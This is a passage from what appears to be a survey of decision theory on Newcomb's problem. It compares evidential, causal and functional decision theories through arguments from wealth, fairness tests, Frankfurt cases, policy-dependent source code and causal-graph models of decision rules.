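We could try to remove this advantage by making the box full equally often for both agents, but then the predictor couldn't be 99% accurate about both. If the box is full with frequency p, the predictor is right with frequency p about an agent that always one-boxes and with frequency 1 − p about an agent that always two-boxes.

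| What the agents have in common | One-boxer's average | Two-boxer's average | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally accurate predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 | 99% for both |
| A box that is full half the time | $500,000 | $501,000 | 50% for both |
| A box that is full 99% of the time | $990,000 | $991,000 | 99% for the one-boxer, 1% for the two-boxer |

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe asks how each of them would do over a long run of games with the same money on offer. Erica replies that if the predictor is reliable about one of them over that run, he can't be reliable about the other.

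We might call a comparison fair if the agents' circumstances differ only in their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides could accept this, but they would disagree about what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the contents of the box must be the same for both agents, and two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead. If it means "give evidence of", the contents may differ, and one-boxers come out $979,000 ahead. The argument from wealth therefore counts against CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading.

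Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to settle the disagreement in 2016 with a game in which an infallible predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, and the agent takes one. Crate B contains more money than A if he predicted A, and the same amount otherwise. A causal decision theorist who knows this is sure she won't take A, so she is also sure he didn't predict A. She then takes C, because it is better than B if he predicted B and no worse if he predicted C. Agents who take A get $1,000,000 and agents who take C get nothing, but the predictor leaves all three crates empty when he foresees C. By the causal standard, an agent who takes C has therefore lost nothing by her choice, so the game leads back to the same disagreement.

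### Blue eyes and a fair coin

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends two-boxers with a game he calls Bluecomb. The day before the game, an observer looks at the player and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer because of her eye colour, and she gives up $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same if the predictor relies on a brain scan that looks for a neural property common among one-boxers.

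One-boxers can accept the verdict on Bluecomb and deny that Newcomb's problem is parallel. In Bluecomb, a player who knows her eye colour learns nothing more about the box from her own choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The observer would also keep giving Blue the million if she started taking both, whereas an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem would stop giving it to a one-boxer who became a regular two-boxer.

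Wells still thinks wealth can be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. In his Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. A player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000, and only their choices explain the difference.

He then adds a predictor and a light to produce a game in which EDT and CDT give different advice. The coin settles what is in the box before the predictor arrives. The predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box and sets the light as follows:

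| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Box holds the invoice | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The player may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. Wells calls this Newcomb Coin Toss. To simplify, suppose the predictor is perfect.

Eva follows EDT. If she sees the light on, buying the box would show that the predictor foresaw a purchase, and after that forecast the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Buying is therefore worth a guaranteed $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667 on average. If she sees the light off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000, so she buys in both cases. Before she looks, however, she values buying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free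 at $1,000. She can foresee that she will buy if she sees the light, whether it is on or off, so she pays $2,000 not to see it, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average.

Casey follows CDT. She is $3,000 better off not buying, whatever the light shows and whatever the box holds, so she looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells offers causal decision theorists a taunt of their own, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" A fair coin filled both women's boxes, so he concludes that Eva is poorer because EDT gives bad advice.

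Eva would do just as well as Casey if she could bind herself to look and then not buy. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so lacking this ability doesn't explain the gap between them.

He rejects an earlier argument against EDT, Arntzenius's case of bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which the causal agent is supposed to bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells her. If she learns that she will lose her next bet, she knows that the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox, so her confidence in a Yankees win must equal her confidence that she will bet against them. Betting on the Yankees has the higher causal value only if that confidence exceeds 2/3. An agent who expects to follow CDT therefore can't be sure that she will bet on the Yankees, because that certainty would make the Red Sox the better bet. In Newcomb Coin Toss, by contrast, CDT's advice doesn't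 depend on what Casey expects to do.

### Where the comparison starts

Ahmed defends EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which EDT's followers have the same opportunities as CDT's and end up poorer. He says Wells's example can be read as four problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. He adds that in another case CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's and end up worse off.

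The figures for Newcomb Coin Toss show how much depends on the point at which we start comparing. Here are the averages for players who look at the light:

| Light | Share of buyers who see it | Buyers' average | Share of non-buyers who see it | Non-buyers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 25% | $3,000 | 75% | $2,667 |
| Off | 75% | −$3,667 | 25% | −$4,000 |
| Either | 100% | −$2,000 | 100% | $1,000 |

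Buyers do better than non-buyers both among players who see the light on and among players who see it off, but they do worse overall because they see it on less often. If we compare players who have the same evidence when they decide whether to buy, EDT's advice does better. But the buyers and non-buyers in that comparison don't have equally good boxes. Among players who see the light on, every buyer has a cheque, while only two-thirds of non-buyers do. The two groups' boxes are equally good only if the comparison starts before anyone looks.

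At that earlier point, the players also have different evidence about what will happen after they look. Eva knows that she will follow EDT later, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. Ahmed objects that this makes the comparison unfair, as Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects to find a million and a two-boxer expects an empty box. If beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their wealth either. This reply works against anyone who uses the argument from wealth to support EDT, but it doesn't establish Wells's stronger claim that his own version of the argument refutes EDT.

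### Wealth held and wealth created

Gallow's Chloe eventually gives up trying to equalise the money on offer. She proposes to judge a choice by how much wealth it creates, compared with what the alternative would have brought in the same circumstances. With two options, A and B, choosing A earns

Σ P(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)],

where K ranges over the ways things might be that the agent can't affect, and V is the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing earns −$1,000. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Chloe can expect $101,000 to be on offer and takes all of it. Erica can expect $901,000 and leaves $1,000 of it behind. Chloe compares her to an heir who makes bad investments and is still rich.

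Erica suggests looking at how much each fortune grew during the game. Chloe answers with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before. Erica's fortune would then not grow during the game when she left the $1,000, although nothing important about the choice has changed.

The two measures give different results in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor predicted that the player would take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

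| Choice | Average takings | What the other envelope would have brought | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe takes X because it wastes less, while Erica takes Y and ends up with twice as much. Erica is not persuaded and has no reason to be. The third column answers the act question with the forecast held fixed, so Chloe's measure assumes what Erica disputes. EDT's followers do not end up with less money than CDT's in any of these games.

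Weatherson has a game in which it does, at least by comparison with one version of CDT. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. Before the game, he has predicted with near certainty what she would announce after heads and after tails, and he uses this to interpret her announcement. If it surprises him or tells him nothing about the coin, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

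| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she announces Up, the demon probably foresaw it and will guess at random, which is worth 34. If she announces Down, he probably foresaw that and will correctly guess tails, which is worth 44, so she announces Down. But because she announces Up only after heads, her announcement reveals how the coin landed, so after heads she gets 40 and never 400. Her average over the whole game is 42.

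Gallow's version of CDT, which for two options is Chloe's rule, gives different advice after tails. Announcing Up brings 12 more than announcing Down if the demon foresaw Up, while announcing Down brings only 4 more than announcing Up if he foresaw Down. The player therefore announces Up after tails too. The demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

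The result doesn't favour CDT in general, because Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson have proposed versions of CDT that agree with EDT here and recommend Down. The result also depends on the 400, which has no bearing on the disputed choice. It is a payoff after heads, when both theories give the same advice, and neither theory considers it after tails. If we replace the 400 with x, the follower of EDT still averages 42, while the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4, so the follower of EDT averages more whenever x is below 60.

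Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use the argument from wealth. The argument concerns which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, but an agent following either theory chooses from the point she has reached. He doesn't apply this objection to theories like FDT, which he thinks fail for other reasons. An agent who chose a whole policy in advance, and let the demon's prediction vary with it, would compare 127 with 42 and announce Up both times.

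### Did the two-boxer have a chance at the million?

Causal decision theorists say that most two-boxers never had an opportunity to get a million. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) tests this claim with examples from debates about free will. These examples are based on a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt about people who act on their own decisions while someone else stands ready to prevent them from doing anything different.

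In Ahmed's version, Jones votes by pressing a button, O for Obama or M for McCain. A surgeon called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones never decides to press M unless a certain pattern has appeared in his brain a few seconds earlier. If the chip detects that pattern, Black makes him vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, Black does nothing, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers would say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

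Ahmed changes the story in two stages. In the first, Black can't control Jones but can reprogram the voting machine. If the chip detects the pattern, either button will record a vote for Obama. Jones now has an opportunity to press M, since nobody would stop him, but no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.

In the second, the machine pays $1,000 for pressing O and nothing for pressing M. If the chip detects the pattern, Black sets the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this.

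| | Pattern detected | Pattern not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Press M | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Press O | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem, with pressing M as one-boxing. By the reasoning about the voting machine, Jones has an opportunity to press M but no opportunity to press it without getting $1 million. He therefore has an opportunity to get $1 million, and can't complain that he lacked one if he presses O and receives $1,000.

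A causal decision theorist will object that the pattern never appeared, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M. Ahmed agrees that Jones lacked the opportunity in that sense, which relies on counterfactuals that don't backtrack. But the pattern never appeared in the first story either, so by the same standard, if Jones had chosen McCain, Black would not have intervened and the vote would have counted. The causal decision theorist must therefore deny that Black took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain.

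Ahmed claims only that if Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the first story, then Jones has an opportunity to get the million in the last story. A causal decision theorist can accept the drawback, since the main question in the free-will debate is whether Jones is responsible for his vote, and he may be responsible either way.

Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in the causal sense is a good excuse, and borrows a case from MacAskill. The transparent box holds a stick of gum. If the predictor foresees one-boxing, the opaque box holds a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. Ahmed is inclined to blame someone who takes both boxes and says that she couldn't have saved the children. Many people will share this reaction, but they may be responding to the sort of person who would take the gum. Gauthier's opponents already distinguish the dispositions it is good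 to have from the acts it is rational to perform.

### Rules that name a program

The predictors discussed so far respond to what an agent will choose. A reader of *Decision Theory FAQ* imagined someone who instead gives $1,000 to everyone who subscribes to decision theory A and nothing to anyone else. Followers of A will be richer, but that is no reason to think A is correct. Functional decision theorists exclude such cases by comparing theories only on fair problems, where payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its choice.

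Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes a similar distinction. He would ignore any problem whose rewards or punishments essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, we learn no more about CDT from their deaths than we would learn about a flu treatment from a trial in which someone poisoned the patients who received it. Newcomb's problem passes Greene's test because the predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever theory leads them to do it.

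A predictor who pays only agents that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet fails the test. Suppose two machines answer "both boxes", one because B comes before O and the other to get the extra $1,000. The predictor pays only the first, even though both act alike.

However, a definition of fairness that excludes this predictor has to count only what the agent would do in the problem at hand. The two machines would act differently if someone renamed the options, so the predictor could otherwise describe his rule as a reward for how agents would behave across many lists of options.

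Newcomb's own version is slightly unfair in this way, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box after a coin toss does the same thing as one who takes it after reasoning, but finds the box empty. The article *Newcomb's Problem* calls this a violation of "algorithm-independence" and suggests using a predictor who can foresee coin tosses instead.

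A rule that names a program but applies regardless of which program the contestant is running is harder to deal with. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, introduced a case of this kind. TDT is timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that also lets accurate predictions vary with an algorithm's output. The predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem and puts a million in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. Then a contestant, who may follow any theory, chooses.

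A TDT contestant reasons that the simulation will make the same choice it makes, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT contestant finds the same full box but does better, taking both boxes and getting $1,001,000. The problem looks fairer than Newcomb's because every contestant faces the same contents and the payoff depends only on which boxes they take.

The result changes if the predictor simulates someone else:

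| Whom the predictor simulates | TDT contestant gets | CDT contestant gets |
|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Whoever is about to choose | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor simulates a CDT agent, the TDT contestant takes both boxes because their contents no longer depend on its own algorithm. The CDT agent also takes both boxes, assuming it doesn't suspect that it might be the simulation.

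The first row resembles the forecast card that mentioned TwoBox by name, which stayed true when OneBox replaced TwoBox. The rule "simulate a TDT agent" is worded the same for every contestant, but the simulation is a forecast of the TDT agent's own choice and, for a CDT agent, a fact about someone else. If the TDT agent's algorithm returned "both boxes", its box would be empty, whereas a CDT agent can take both without changing the contents. Greene's test doesn't clearly exclude the case, since the predictor never checks which theory the contestant follows.

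In an example from functional decision theorists, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose, for illustration, that every contestant chooses Left or Right, and anyone who differs from the copy wins $1,000. If the copy chooses Right, a program that always outputs "Left" wins, and the FDT agent, which also chooses Right, gets nothing. The FDT agent could not have won by choosing Left, although the prize looks available to anyone who does. If its function returned "Left", the copy would choose Left too, and the prize would go to those who chose Right.

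The FDT agent therefore can't win. If the keeper replaces the copy with a program that always outputs "Left", the FDT agent can win by choosing Right, and the program that always outputs "Left" always loses. Functional decision theorists suggest comparing each agent's result in the game built around itself. They would compare an FDT agent that has to differ from an FDT agent with a CDT agent that has to differ from a CDT agent. They admit that they have no general method for finding the corresponding version of a problem or telling whether one exists.

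Replacing the name with "whoever is choosing" often works, as in the last row of the table. But it also settles the question being debated, because the forecast is then about whichever design we put in the problem. A causal decision theorist can agree that the new problem treats every design by the same rule and still say that it offers two-boxers less money.

### No neutral way to keep score

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld doubts that any measure could decide between the theories. He argues that there is no agreed way to tell which of two theories does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because it is fairly easy to find a plausible measure to match each plausible theory.

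Greene's work shows how easy it is, although he draws a more hopeful conclusion. He treats decision problems as imaginary experiments, in which the experimenter varies one thing, keeps certain others constant, and records how much money results:

| What the experimenter varies | What happens to the forecast | Ordinary Newcomb problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Stays fixed | Take both | Take both |
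| The act | Varies along with the act | Take one | Take both |
| The agent's decision theory | Responds to the theory | Take one | Take one |

The first experiment leads to the same recommendation as CDT, and the second to the same recommendation as EDT. Greene prefers the third. It seems odd to him that rationality should hold an agent back once we have removed differences in ability, belief and luck.

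He starts the third experiment when an agent could first adopt a decision theory, a limit that functional decision theorists would not impose. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory had no influence on it, and an experiment that lets the forecast vary tests whatever produced the agent. So even people who agree to vary the theory can disagree about which predictions should vary with it.

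Testing the theories in a simulated world to see which earns most would not avoid the problem. Someone would have to decide how often the world contains Newcomb's problems, blackmailers and coin tosses, and Weatherson's x shows that changing a single payoff can reverse the ranking. The post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a definite fact about which theory is better, comparing the dispute to an argument about the best programming language. That denial may be too strong, because Oesterheld's point leaves open that one measure is right, as long as we have reasons for choosing it that don't come from the scores.

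Some critics think that FDT and CDT can't be compared on performance because the theories differ on what the agent is. CDT treats the agent as a particular physical thing, while FDT treats it as, in effect, an algorithm that may be running in several places. When two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist sees two agents who can't affect each other, while a functional decision theorist sees one agent whose choice takes effect on both machines. If so, the theories address two different problems, and it means little to say that one outperforms the other.

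The critics illustrate this with a deliberately silly rival, "genetic decision theory", which defines an agent as whatever carries a certain set of genes, so identical twins count as one agent. The theory tells the twins to cooperate, on the ground that they will either both cooperate or both defect. Two twins who follow it do better than two who follow CDT, but nobody would take this as evidence that people are their genes. The critics want to settle what counts as an agent, on grounds other than monetary gain, before comparing decision theories.

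The obvious reply is that experience can refute the genetic theory. Twins often choose differently, and a follower of the theory who meets a twin raised on CDT will cooperate while the twin defects. Copies of a program given the same input do make the same choice, which is a good reason to predict another player's choice from its algorithm rather than its genes. But a causal decision theorist can also be certain that the other machine will match hers and still deny that she is choosing for both.

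## Letting the program or the decision rule vary in the model, 2020 to 2026

If causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what an agent is, it may help to include the agent's program or decision rule in the model and let it vary between the imagined cases, as the act does. Several writers tried this from 2020 on. Jessica Taylor began by asking what an agent should think after reading its own code.

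### A robot that reads its own code

In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A. It believes it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and finds that A outputs X. It then wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. If its code is still A in the imagined case, then A must output Y on the same observations for which it actually outputs X, which makes the question a counterpossible.

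Taylor proposed two ways to avoid this. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. The robot performs one series of acts and receives one series of observations. Before it acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what follows from each option, as proof-based agents do. Once it knows that A outputs X, every statement of the form "if I did Y, then..." is trivially true, so it can no longer compare its options this way.

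Taylor worries that this answer makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. For instance, an engineer who has already simulated TwoBox can no longer say in these terms that it should have taken one box. A commenter replied that such relativism is harmless because whoever knows more is closer to the truth, but the engineer's extra knowledge is what prevents her from making the comparison.

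Taylor's other answer is that the code would have been different. She calls this policy-dependent source code. One program can't implement two policies, so if the robot's policy were to do Y on reading "A", its code would not be A. Provided that what it reads is accurate, it would then have read something else, perhaps "B", and its act would have depended on what its policy prescribes for that reading:

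| Policy on reading "A" | Policy on reading "B" | What the robot reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X or Y | "A" | X |
| Y | X | "B" | X |
| Y | Y | "B" | Y |

We assume that A implements the first policy and B implements whichever other policy we are imagining. The robot went wrong when it asked what would have happened if it had read "A" and then done Y. This could not happen if the reading were accurate, and we can describe the remaining cases without an impossible world.

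The robot's reading now depends on what it would do afterwards. Taylor gives up the usual assumption that what an agent has seen can depend only on what it did earlier, and she admits that this makes decision problems harder to analyse. The dependence also goes further back. If the robot's code were B, its programmers would have written B, so something about them would have been different too. Taylor expects such a chain to end in different initial conditions, different laws of physics or a different random event, and she thinks none of these need involve a contradiction.

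In Newcomb's problem, this answer gives the prediction the same status as the robot's reading. For TwoBox, supposing that it takes one box means supposing that the machine contained another program, such as OneBox, all along. A predictor who reads the code at noon would then have found OneBox and filled the opaque box. This is the same as the replacement question when the program is replaced before the prediction.

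Policy-dependent source code also avoids the spurious proofs that affect proof-based agents. A proof that A outputs X does not make "I do Y" absurd, because an agent that does Y has different code. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

### Which other program?

Abram Demski, who had described the Troll Bridge problem a year earlier, asked why changing the code was any better than keeping it and imagining that it ran differently. He thought the change raised the same kind of difficulty, since the new code may not fit with the process the programmers used to write the original. He also argued that if the agent ignores everything it has worked out about its code, we have no reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which behaviour. Taylor answered that the agent should set aside only what it has observed and still use what it has worked out by logic.

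That answer does not refute Demski's main objection. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two paths. The left path has always paid $10 and the right path $5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite what it has learned. The most probable world containing such a program may be very different from ours. Perhaps programs that fail at this simple task mostly exist in worlds where the task rarely occurs and the right path is much more likely to pay $100.

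A small probability of the $100 would be enough to mislead the agent. If it assigns probability q to getting $100 and otherwise expects $5, the expected value of going right is $5 + q × $95, which exceeds $10 when q is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. The agent then goes right and gets $5.

Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because it means supposing that a program known to pick the best option goes right when left is obviously best. If the agent goes right, it is more reasonable to conclude that it isn't a pure optimizer. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should therefore expect to find, when it inspects its code, that it isn't a pure optimizer.

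Demski thought this missed his point and made the example more specific. He described a series of programs with built-in exceptions, in which the Nth program goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. He supposed that the worlds producing such programs vary a great deal, and that one in ten offers far more than the real world does. By about N = 10, there will probably be an exceptional program in a very attractive world. Once the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, that program's exception applies, and going right looks like evidence that the agent is that program. The agent goes right until it has gone left less than 90% of the time, and then the cycle repeats. If left pays $10 and right pays $5, it averages about $9.50 a turn when it could have had $10. Demski admitted that he was being loose about how such an agent would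 reason.

Taylor then set out three explanations for an agent's going right when it thinks its goal favours going left:

- Going right does serve that goal best.
- The agent has some other goal.
- The agent isn't maximising anything.

Keeping the code fixed commits us to the first explanation, which she considered by far the strangest, though the other two may also involve unusual worlds. She also saw a resemblance to the smoking lesion and to EDT, because both EDT and her proposal treat what sort of agent one is as a result of one's choice. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example.

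He seems to be correct about that. Taylor's reply shows that it would be very strange for an optimizer to go right, but the agent needs to know what the right path pays, and it pays $5 to any program that takes it. When an FDT agent supposes that her function returns "right", she still takes the payment to be $5, because it doesn't depend on her function, and she goes left.

One commenter suggested replacing A with a program that is identical except that it returns Y in this situation, and leaving the rest of the world unchanged. Taylor accepted this as one version of her proposal. It gives the correct value for the right-hand path, but only because we have decided in advance that the path's payment should stay the same. Taylor also warned that inserting a special case into the code is the kind of "stupid" change that could be punished in a Troll Bridge problem. Another commenter pointed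 out that her proposal doesn't specify a single replacement program. Taylor agreed, but thought the choice makes no difference in most problems.

Taylor later moved towards her first answer. She had modelled a choice between a $5 and a $10 bill in linear logic, a system in which drawing a conclusion from a premise uses it up. The agent begins with one premise, that it is at the start of the problem. From this it can derive that it has $5 or that it has $10, but not both. It can't use the fact that it runs a certain program until it has acted, so it can't rule out either option beforehand. Afterwards there is a fact about only one of the options.

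A commenter warned that an agent could go wrong in problems with predictors if it could use the fact about its output only once. In Newcomb's problem, a program's output affects both the forecast and the act, so such an agent would lose the connection between them. Taylor's model avoids this by treating outputs as ordinary facts that the agent can use any number of times.

### Separate variables for the act and the rule

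Causal graphs offer another way to let the program vary without imagining a different history behind it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give every ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences how the predictor forecasts this agent, so the graph has two chains:

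    decision rule → act → payoff
    decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

Suppose the agent has a two-boxing rule and the predictor is perfect. We intervene on the act by setting it to one-boxing and deleting the arrow from the rule to the act. The rule still prescribes two-boxing, so the predictor still predicts it. The opaque box is empty and the agent gets $0.

To intervene on the rule, we replace it with a one-boxing rule and leave every arrow below it in place. The agent then one-boxes. The prediction mechanism also changes, so the forecast becomes one-boxing and the agent gets $1,000,000. A fixed program doesn't have to return a different output, because the agent has a different rule in the imagined case.

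MacDermott and colleagues write FDT as follows, with D̃ standing for the rule and U for the payoff:

E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

FDT differs from CDT here in being "updateless", meaning that it varies the rule and ignores the observation, and in using a logical rather than a physical notion of dependence. The second difference matters when twins running the same source code play a prisoner's dilemma, because a change of rule affects both machines only under the logical notion.

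Since the two differences are independent, MacDermott and colleagues can combine them in other ways and see what each contributes:

| Theory | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that uses its observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
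| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, although every arrow in its graph stands for a physical cause. So one-boxing doesn't require the logical notion of dependence, the most disputed part of FDT, but making twins cooperate without relying on evidence does.

A traditional causal decision theorist would not accept that updateless CDT is a form of CDT. At two o'clock, an agent who supposes that her rule is different is supposing that it was already different at noon, when the predictor examined her. She can't cause that, just as she can't change the contents of the box. The graph doesn't show this because it has one variable for the rule at all times. To represent a programmer who installs OneBox at one o'clock, the graph would need one variable for the rule at noon and another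 for the rule at two, and only the first would have an arrow to the prediction mechanism. Neal makes the related point that a person's thinking before the predictor sets up the boxes might influence the prediction, so EDT and CDT are sure to disagree only if the person has ample time to think afterwards.

The separate variable for the rule also shows why some versions of the transparent problem are badly defined. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if he predicts one-boxing, and the agent's rule is to take one box only when the million is missing. If he predicts one-boxing, she sees the million and takes both boxes. If he predicts two-boxing, she sees an empty box and takes one, so he is wrong either way. In a graph, this appears as a loop in which the act and the forecast determine each other. MacDermott and colleagues propose that accurate forecasts should always depend on the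 rule and never on the act. The predictor then forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million, which has a definite answer for every rule.

MacDermott and colleagues also explain how an experimenter could learn the effects of changing an agent's act or its rule. She would randomly assign acts to similar agents in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, or randomly assign rules and observe how the forecasts change. Logical changes allow no such experiment, so they suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute for FDT. It needs only statistics about how agents with various rules have fared, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

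*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a paper from 2026, puts a dependence of this kind into working code.

The paper's agents learn from rewards and plan for the worst case they consider possible. An agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads that policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

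At α = 1 the forecast matches the policy exactly, and at α = 0.5 it doesn't depend on the policy. With the usual amounts of money, one-boxing is better when α is above 0.5005. The agents found the best policy at every accuracy tested, which confirms that a learner can cope with such a predictor. However, the programmers had already decided that the forecast would vary with the policy.

### A belief system that predicts a decision system

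A rule can also vary because the agent doesn't know which rule it has. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent, Alice, into Emma, who forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, who makes decisions. Emma rates a decision X by E(R | X), the reward she expects given that Dan makes it. Hoang calls this a counterfactual, although it is the quantity that EDT uses.

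Emma can do this only if she gives every option some positive probability. Hoang thinks this requirement is realistic, because even if Emma has just inspected Dan, he may change slightly before he runs. The requirement excludes the case of TwoBox, in which the part that forms beliefs has read the code and is certain of the output.

Hoang proves that no agent divided in this way can be sure of choosing well by Emma's standard. In the proof, Dan takes one of n closed boxes. Emma is certain that a predictor shares her data and starting beliefs, and so can work out how likely she thinks Dan is to take each box. She must give at least one box a probability of 1/n or less. The predictor puts the reward in the first such box and leaves the others empty.

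Emma can repeat this calculation, so she knows where the reward is. She also thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of taking that box, so she gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to his making a bad decision. With two boxes, if she is 70% sure that Dan will take the first, the reward is in the second and she is 70% sure he will miss it. With ten boxes, she is at least 90% sure he will miss it.

Hoang concludes that making the best choice by Emma's standard is a property a decision may have, not a procedure an agent can follow. The proof depends on the predictor placing the reward according to Emma's beliefs rather than what Dan will do. If a programmer secretly replaced Dan with a program that takes the right box, the reward would stay where it was and the new program would collect it. If Emma were told before the predictor placed the reward, her beliefs would change and he would place it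 elsewhere.

Hoang next applies the division to a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor uses his data to calculate a probability ω that Dan will take one box. He then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ω, and fills the opaque box on heads. Emma believes that he shares her starting beliefs and has all her data, and possibly more. Let p be her own probability that Dan takes one box, and σ² the variance of ω as she sees it, which measures how far she expects his extra data to move his estimate away from hers. Hoang derives:

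- P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p
- P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The gap between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). If r is the amount in the transparent box and R the possible amount in the opaque one, Emma prefers one-boxing if and only if

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

With the usual amounts, the left side is 0.001. Suppose Emma thinks Dan is equally likely to take one box or two, and that ω is equally likely to have either of two values:

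| Possible values of ω | σ²/(p(1 − p)) | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | $520,000 | $481,000 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.9604 | $980,200 | $20,800 |

In the first row, the predictor knows nothing about Dan that Emma doesn't, so Emma learns nothing about the box from Dan's choice. In the last row, the predictor knows far more about Dan than she does, and Dan's choice is strong evidence of what the predictor found.

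The theorem requires the predictor to have all of Emma's data. If she has all of the predictor's data instead, she already knows ω and should prefer two-boxing, provided she thinks the coin toss is independent of what Dan does. If each has data that the other lacks, Hoang has no proof, though he expects one-boxing to look better the more the predictor knows. Emma's preference depends on how much the predictor knows about Dan beyond what she knows herself, which the predictor's accuracy rate doesn't measure. Hoang's condition gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take one box.

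### Imposing a decision theory on a population

Sjölander's model from June 2026, which also gives the agent's decision theory its own variable, shows how large the effect on forecasts must be before a policy-maker should prefer one theory to another. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the forecast was two-boxing and 0 otherwise. With x for the small sum and z for the large one, the payoff is

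U = xA + z(1 − Y).

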